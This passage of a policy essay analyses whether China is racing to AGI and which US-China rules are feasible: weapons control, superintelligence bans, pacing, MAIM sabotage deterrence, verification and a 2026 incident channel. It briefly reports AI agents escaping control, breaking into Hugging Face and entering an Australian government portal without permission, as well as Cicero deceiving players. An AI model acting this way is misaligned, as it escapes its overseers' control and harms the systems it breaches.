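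The five-year plan is harder to interpret. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the relevant clause as a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The plan's next sentence calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific large models side by side, and its word for "general-purpose" is the same two characters translated as "general" in the clause before. That favours the modest reading. But it would be odd for China to explore paths to general-purpose models when it already has them. The clause therefore probably refers to something more advanced than today's chatbots, whether or not the government had the American idea of AGI in mind.

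Experts also translate the term differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as "artificial general intelligence". The writer Johanna Costigan uses "general-purpose AI", but thinks the term is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think people exaggerate the importance of the translation. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The Chinese term also has a similar origin. Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, proposed it for the same concept. Goertzel preferred its word order but worried that people would misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI".

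This is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean, but officials may use the term more loosely. According to Heide, the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, quoted the Politburo statement and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes more than a chatbot but doesn't compare the system with people. So no single translation will suit every document, and a count of how often Chinese officials mention "AGI" is of little use unless someone has checked the context of each mention.

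### What Beijing has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, set three goals in its 2017 AI plan. According to the OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, China was to keep level with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its AI industry was to be worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion. A country could meet all of these goals without building AGI.

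The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case that AGI was a goal from early on. It argues that the 2017 plan established general intelligence as a research target by referring to the mathematical theory of "general artificial intelligence". But it also claims that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, even though the passage it quotes contains the term. That passage describes research topics and does not set a national goal.

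The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It covers uses ranging from crop breeding and elderly care to local government paperwork. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the State Council document never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

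The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless finds "AGI-linked targets" in it, such as AI models for science, AI agents sold as a service and companies organised around AI. That standard is too broad, since it would also count an American insurer that buys a customer-service agent as pursuing AGI. The foundation argues more persuasively that Beijing treats frontier research and adoption as two parts of one strategy. The same document supports new model designs and very large computing clusters, and encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories".

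Both sides can also quote President Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), quotes in its headline his instruction to "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". The Jamestown Foundation emphasises that he also asked for advances in basic theory and urged China to "seize the decisive opportunity". Those requests add little evidence that China is racing to build AGI, because a leader can want an advantage in AI without wanting AGI.

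The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina forum. Only one clause concerns general AI, and Costigan notes that the government's annual work report, published the same month, does not mention AGI. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, that clause's phrase "exploring pathways" implies neither a near-term date nor confidence in any particular method. Trivium China suggests that Beijing may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. This position is close to the American government's in 2016, when officials thought AGI deserved some attention but should have little effect on policy.

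In a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant relays the argument that even half a sentence about AGI in the plan could direct money to it, because the plan's priorities usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted. If that is right, provincial programmes in 2027 should include funding for AGI.

Recent observers mostly agree that China's priority is adopting AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the five-year plan this way, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. This desire for control gives the government a reason to be wary of AGI, which it might not be able to control.

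### Money and chips

Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has raised from investors with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because the richest Chinese developers fund AI with money from their other businesses. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Even so, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

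It is less clear what the gap shows about China's aims. American export controls limit China's supply of chips, so it is hard to tell whether China does not want to race for AGI or cannot get enough chips to do so. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital. That explains their behaviour well, but it also means they might behave differently if they had more chips.

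How Beijing uses the chips it has is better evidence. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to concentrate computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American manner would need. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a national network meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, and a push to move companies onto shared cloud services. These measures would help thousands of firms use AI but are poorly suited to training one enormous model. However, the five-year plan raises the possibility of very large clusters. If the government builds them and reserves them for a few developers, the case that it is racing will become much stronger.

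Chinese scientists also disagree more than American ones about whether computing power is the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it, and he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Someone who shares their view might spend the money on robots, so the robot figures could be evidence of an AGI programme after all, though most of the robots in Chinese factories are unrelated to one.

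### Companies and cities with larger aims

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said so publicly. In September 2025, Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

They have local support. In 2020, the city of Beijing backed the founding of Zhu's institute to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities, a goal close to AGI however the Chinese term is translated. In its 2023 measures, according to Heide, the city called the need for computing power "urgent", arranged for Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise it, and encouraged research on making AI follow human intentions. In April 2025, Shanghai announced a programme with subfields including embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence.

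The Jamestown Foundation treats all this as one project directed by the Party. But Charles Sun of Yale, writing in the DigiChina forum, finds that the state influences firms by changing what is profitable, not by telling them which models to build. One example is a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Companies then adapt their models to Chinese chips to win public contracts. On this account, Wu's ambitions are Alibaba's own, and the government tolerates them because pursuing them also produces models that factories and hospitals can use.

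The same distinction between government and companies applies to the United States, where companies also lead AI development. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser in the Trump administration, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory in the AI race as a world that runs on American technology. American officials have since used grander language, but for part of this period neither government was clearly committed to building AGI, while companies in both countries said they were.

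There are signs that Chinese aims are shifting. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Pursuing self-improvement matters more than using the word "AGI", because self-improvement might make a small lead decisive.

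In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival and has goals that conflict with people's expectations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article is evidence that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, but not that they want to build it first. Some readers think it expresses only the journal's own view. The article does not recommend a slowdown.

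jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception. The overall picture in December 2026 is of several Chinese companies trying to build AGI and a government that supports them for mostly other reasons. That is enough for a commercial race. It is not a race between states of the kind that the American commission had in mind when it called for a Manhattan Project in 2024.

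### The argument that the race is American-made

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, argues that American companies are racing one another to AGI, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". According to the essay, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they even want it.

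Transformer traces the story back to 2017, when, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Under President Biden, the story became more theoretical, holding that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the resulting idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

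The article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his argument. The story of a race can be true even if it serves the interests of the people who tell it. The claim Altman allegedly made in 2017 has no visible support, but someone who made the same claim about Alibaba's aims today could quote its chief executive.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that most of his evidence about official policy is sound but not reassuring, because goals can change quickly. Mentions of AI rose from six in one five-year plan to 52 in the next, and Trivium China remarks that AI agents got into the new plan only months after they became popular. A government that wanted to switch from adoption to AGI could also use the engineers, data centres and general-purpose models it had already supported. The Jamestown Foundation's claim that the two aims reinforce each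 other supports this reply, even for readers who doubt its account of Beijing's intentions.

Xi could announce an AGI programme tomorrow, but he could not get the chips for it that quickly, and the United States has far more computing power. Other countries would probably notice the purchases and construction before the programme had caught up. The possibility of such an announcement gives the United States a reason to keep watching Chinese data centres, but it does not show that China has already decided to race.

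China's intentions also matter less than either side suggests. Thompson describes the argument that the United States cannot slow down because China would keep going. That can be true even if China does not want AGI, because Chinese companies that keep improving their models to sell to factories will still catch up with an American industry that has paused. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that a government that isn't desperate to be first should be easier to reach an agreement with, and this seems right. His evidence therefore supports negotiating with China more than it supports assuming that China will stop advancing.

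### Whether race talk prevents regulation

Companies and officials have used the race as an argument against rules. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from Washington. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Advertisements for a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws made the same point. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" between people and military AI.

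The argument's effect on what governments did is harder to show. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, despite the advertisements. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Sacks then cited the model as proof that Trump had been right. But R1 cannot have been the cause, because the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal the order.

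Policymakers have also used the race story to justify some very strict regulation. According to Transformer, Biden restricted chip exports partly because of fear that China might reach AGI first. Nvidia calls those controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Since people can use the race story to argue both for and against the same policy, it probably persuades people less than its critics fear. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," which suggests that people often invoke China to support policies they already want.

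Still, legislators may never propose a rule if they expect to be called soft on China, and nobody can count those cases the way they can count failed bills and vetoes. The story that China is racing can also limit regulation without preventing it. Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown, for example, can go only as far as America's lead over China allows, and overestimating how hard China is racing would make that limit tighter than it needs to be.

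### Whether race talk could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. These included conflict and less attention to safety. They accepted that this description partly reflected real changes, such as China's plans for global leadership. But describing a race can also help to cause one. Arbel and Tokson explain this with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. One country invests to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and invests too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right.

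A false story about an arms race can precede a real one, as happened in the Cold War. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellites soon showed that the United States was far ahead, but it went on to deploy about a thousand long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had matched that number by about the end of the decade. This doesn't prove that the false story caused the race, because Moscow had other reasons to build missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

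For AI, the best evidence concerns chips. American officials restricted exports partly because they feared losing a race to AGI. Triolo describes the Chinese five-year plan that followed as more concerned with security than the one before it, and Trivium China reports that it calls for "extraordinary measures" towards technological self-reliance. So American fears do seem to have changed Chinese policy, by making China more determined to make its own chips. Doing so would help China to build AGI, but it is not the same as deciding to build it.

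There is weaker evidence that talk of a race affects Chinese debates about safety. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. The complaint is believable, but it is only one remark, and *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival more than a year later, even though American talk of a race was at least as prominent by then.

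American products may have influenced China more than American speeches have. The Politburo first promoted 通用人工智能 after ChatGPT had shown what a language model could do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that learning only that the method worked was enough to redirect competitors' efforts. If so, each new American model could lead Chinese companies to follow, even if American companies stopped mentioning China.

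## Which rules and norms each view makes possible

The limits that the American and Chinese governments can agree on depend partly on which kind of AI they have in mind. People who think of AI as a set of tools usually want rules about particular uses, such as whether a drone may choose its own targets, while those who expect AGI want rules about what companies build, because a system that can do almost anything has too many uses to regulate one by one. So far, the two governments have agreed only on limits to particular uses, and none of these is legally binding.

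### Human control of weapons

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. They have agreed to test military AI for its intended uses, train the people who operate it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force and no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, so it covers both a program that recognises tanks and a general-purpose model that drafts battle plans.

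The first version also had a clause on keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out. China accepted a similar commitment in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers the decision but not the warnings and advice behind it, which matter just as much. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more could have helped start a nuclear war, even though people were in control throughout.

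Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A rule about any military decision would apply to the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, while a rule about major actions probably would not. "Involved" is also a weak word, since a commander who launches a swarm of drones in the morning is in some sense involved in what they attack in the afternoon. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)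 reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Autonomous weapons may eventually get more detailed rules. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing such rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

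The effect of a ban on autonomous weapons will depend heavily on how they are defined. In 2018 China proposed to the same forum that a lethal autonomous weapon should be lethal, act without any human control, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The last characteristic sounds more like a fear about AGI than a description of a weapon. Almost no army would want such a machine, and a drone that can be switched off would fall outside the definition, so a government that uses this definition can support a ban without giving up any weapons it has.

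### Bans and slowdowns

The best-known call for a ban on what companies build is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a non-binding petition published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so companies could build AGI, and even AI that automates AI research, without breaking the ban. If recursive self-improvement works as its proponents expect, a permitted system could become a prohibited one very quickly.

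In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legally binding ban on superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity". The word "or" makes the ban much wider, because it can then cover narrow AI. A program that could do nothing but design unstoppable viruses would count as superintelligence. That may be good policy, but most people don't use the word that way.

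The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Deception is a poor sign that superintelligence is near, because even Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 only to play the board game Diplomacy, misled other players. Read literally, this part of the bill could ban many existing chatbots, although Casar said that it would not pause all AI.

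Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the bill would regulate companies' plans as well as their products. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review each plan before development and decide whether to approve the finished system for public use. Work on advanced AI would stop until the department was set up and had written its rules. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

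Amodei has proposed slowing frontier development instead of stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules written to suit them. That is a reasonable worry about any law a company proposes for its own industry, though this one would restrict Anthropic too.

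The waiting period is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, and its effect would grow as AI research got faster. If a company takes six months to build each generation of models and can't usefully start on the next while it waits, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months, so the company produces a third fewer generations a year. If AI has cut the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to four months, and the company produces three quarters fewer. Officials would need a way to measure "much stronger", but they would not have to decide whether anything was AGI.

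### Tool AI without AGI

Some people who want to prohibit AGI would still allow other kinds of very capable AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build what he calls tool AI, which has one or two of these qualities, but not systems with all three. He would enforce this partly with limits on computing power and partly with liability law, which would be strictest for developers of systems that combine all three qualities.

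Tool AI in this sense can be narrow, like AlphaFold, or general, like a model that would answer questions on any subject but never act by itself. Bengio has proposed building a similar system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals in it. Systems like these could, in principle, provide most of the medical and scientific benefits that people hope to get from AI.

The difficulty with a tool-AI rule is that autonomy is easy to add. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, free software that fed the model's answers back to it as new instructions so that it could pursue a goal step by step. It worked badly only because the model was not yet good enough. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers would prefer agents, because an agent saves them from having to act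 on its advice themselves. He was right, and the strongest models now work as agents. A tool-AI rule adopted today would therefore require companies to withdraw existing products, whereas one adopted in 2016 might have prevented their release.

A rule against AGI would be harder for China to accept if it strictly limited autonomy, even though a government that cares more about adopting AI than about reaching AGI should find it easy to give up AGI. Beijing's "AI Plus" targets for 2030 include the use of AI agents nearly everywhere, and a strict limit would force it to abandon some of those targets. A limit that applied only to the most capable agents would interfere with them much less.

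### Deterrence by sabotage

All these proposals depend on governments or companies agreeing to restrain themselves. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of rivals could restrain them instead. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has four steps:

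1. A state that controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. They could spy on the project, secretly tamper with its training runs, attack its power supply or cooling with computer viruses, and finally bomb its data centres.
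4. Each state knows this, expects a bid for superintelligence to fail, and does not make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. States would still be free to compete in chips, drones and the use of AI in their economies.

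MAIM requires much more from intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence does. Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to detect an attack on itself, whereas MAIM requires it to detect when a rival's research project has become dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. Satellites can spot new data centres but not better algorithms, and the same data centre could be used to train a superintelligence or to run a chatbot for millions of customers.

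Suppose that American analysts are watching 20 large Chinese AI projects, one of which is a genuine bid for superintelligence. They recognise a genuine bid 90 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10 per cent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A government could tolerate this error rate if it responded to alarms with more spying, but if it responded with missile strikes, it would probably start a war over an ordinary project, such as a chatbot.

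The threshold for sabotage is just as unclear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about a project in which AI does the research and improves itself very quickly. But companies are handing their research over to AI gradually, and no single step seems to justify bombing a data centre. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it announces a precise limit, its rival can stop just short of it. A defender of MAIM could fairly reply that nuclear deterrence also has vague limits and has lasted despite them. However, nuclear powers have had decades and several frightening crises to learn how their rivals interpret those limits.

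Sabotage might also fail, or work only for a while. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI developer could likewise move its work to hidden or better protected sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that this kind of strategy has two conflicting aims. A country can discourage attacks by protecting its AI projects or reassure its rivals by leaving the projects open to attack, but it cannot fully do both. Leaving them open would not be simple for the United States anyway, because its AI industry is large, has many backups and is mostly privately owned. AI companies there are also trying to keep out the Chinese spies whom MAIM relies on to detect a dangerous project. Mueller prefers measures that help with one aim without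 undermining the other, such as better ways to identify who carried out a secret attack. He also advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

### A cartel to separate military from civilian AI

In the same volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike and are part of almost everything, so an inspector checking a limit on military AI would have to see commercial and military secrets unrelated to it. They think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would fail for this reason. States could let nuclear inspectors into their power plants because the plants revealed little about their tanks and aircraft.

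Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a self-steering cargo vessel could become a warship if someone added missile launchers. But they argue that governments can sometimes choose to make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart again. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles had similar launch sites. The militaries later moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish.

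Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable instead of limiting it. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in a way that people can check. Regular audits would confirm that members were complying. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to buy its military AI, much as customers of Nuclear Suppliers Group members must accept safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join to get government contracts and keep their access to markets.

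A state that wants to hide a military system will leave out the watermark, so inspectors will need other evidence that the system is military. Separate hardware is better because it is harder to remove, but it would stop armies from buying cheap commercial models, which is one of AI's main attractions for them. These measures would be more useful for preventing misunderstandings between states that are not trying to cheat. For example, a recognisable delivery drone is less likely to cause a panic at a border.

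The cartel and MAIM rest on opposite assumptions about AGI. Vaynman and Volpe write that their cartel can work only if being first to AGI does not give a state an overwhelming chance to eliminate its adversaries. If it did, the temptation to cheat would be too great for any state to join. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage is credible because being first might bring such an advantage. The arguments for the two proposals cannot both be sound, though a government that is unsure which is right can still support parts of each.

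### What inspectors could see and what cheats could gain

Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspections is strongest when a rule depends on what a piece of software does. It is weaker when the rule depends on something bulky. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use without reading any code, though this reveals only roughly what the chips are doing. The main proposals differ a good deal in this respect:

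| Rule | What an inspector could observe | Whether civilian and military work look different | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear launches | Almost nothing, since command systems are secret | Yes | A slightly faster launch |
| No fully autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not its software settings in a war | Often not, especially for drones | An advantage in battle, above all when the enemy jams radio links |
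| No superintelligence | Large data centres, chips and electricity use | No | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| A wait before a stronger model builds the next | Its use inside the company, if evaluators work there | No | Up to three months of faster research |
| Marks on military AI | The marks, where they exist | Yes, if everybody complies | The ability to hide a military build-up |

A norm can work without inspectors if few people want to break it. The rule on nuclear launches is nearly impossible to verify, but this hardly matters because a president gains very little by letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war and has strong reasons not to. The exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation.

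A ban on superintelligence has the opposite problem. Inspectors could observe something useful, but a successful cheat might gain everything. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, an undetected cheat gains *G*, and a detected one pays a penalty *P*. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* > *dP*, or equivalently if *d* < *G*/(*G* + *P*). With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, inspectors can deter cheating by catching slightly more than 9 per cent of cheats. If the gain is 100 and the penalty stays the same, they have to catch about 91 per cent.

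People who think AGI would bring a decisive advantage therefore need much stricter inspections than people who want to regulate particular uses, and the belief that makes a ban seem urgent to them also makes it harder to enforce. But this calculation assumes that superintelligence would benefit the government that builds it. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence will see *G* as small or even negative, and might comply even if inspections are very weak, so evidence about the risk of losing control is useful to negotiators as well as engineers.

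The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a ban has no inspectors and a government thinks cheating is worthwhile. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through institutes supposedly doing civilian research. AI laboratories would provide even better cover, because their civilian work is real and very valuable.

The hardest problem in verifying limits on autonomous weapons is that their software can change after an inspection. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a person's permission to fire, and an update might remove that requirement the next day. Records of past attacks would be better evidence than the drone itself, but an army at war is unlikely to share them. These limits may depend more on soldiers, courts and journalists than on inspectors, as many of the laws of war already do.

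### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The two governments have so far chosen a much less demanding form of cooperation, talks without inspections. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their negotiators discussed AI again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of that visit, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, the American one from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit and the Chinese one from the State Council.

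| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
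| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text shows no sign of this, and Xinhua's first report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), also used "AI" throughout. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation, but his government did not adopt it.

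The American text appeared a few days before Trump's renaming order, when a reader could reasonably have thought that the Americans wanted to discuss superintelligence and the Chinese wanted to discuss everything from chatbots to factory robots. The order then gave SI the same meaning as AI in US law, so the two texts now cover roughly the same technology. The confusion has continued in the press, where the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the dialogue as being about "superintelligence", written as one word.

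The difference between "by" and "in" is small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. It matters more that neither text requires a government to report anything, sets a deadline for reporting, or limits what anyone may build. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted to keep it that way. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

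### Which incidents would qualify

Stan notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese side seems to have been more concerned with AI escaping control. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) named out-of-control agents among the main risks the planned emergency line should address. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, also mentioned models that escape or go out of control.

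Loss of control and threats to national security overlap, but they differ in some realistic cases. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents was plainly a loss of control, but it may not have threatened anyone's national security. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. That case sounds more serious, though the government was neither American nor Chinese. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Washington might well see a threat to national security, but the model would have done exactly what its users wanted. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against "misuse or malicious use", so China might accept such a case, but it might also treat the call as an accusation.

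People who worry about AGI would most want to hear about a model that had begun to improve itself much faster than its developers expected, but this is also the incident a government has the most reason to hide. A rival would learn from the report that the project was ahead and, if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, could also learn what to attack.

Nuclear safety offers a clearer model. After the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention in 1986 that requires them to notify others of a nuclear accident if radioactive material might cross a border and affect another country's safety. A similar rule for AI could require states to notify others when an agent escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. This rule would cover the Australian case but not a failed experiment that stayed inside the laboratory. It would also not cover rapid self-improvement,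 but governments are more likely to follow a rule that does not require them to reveal their best research.

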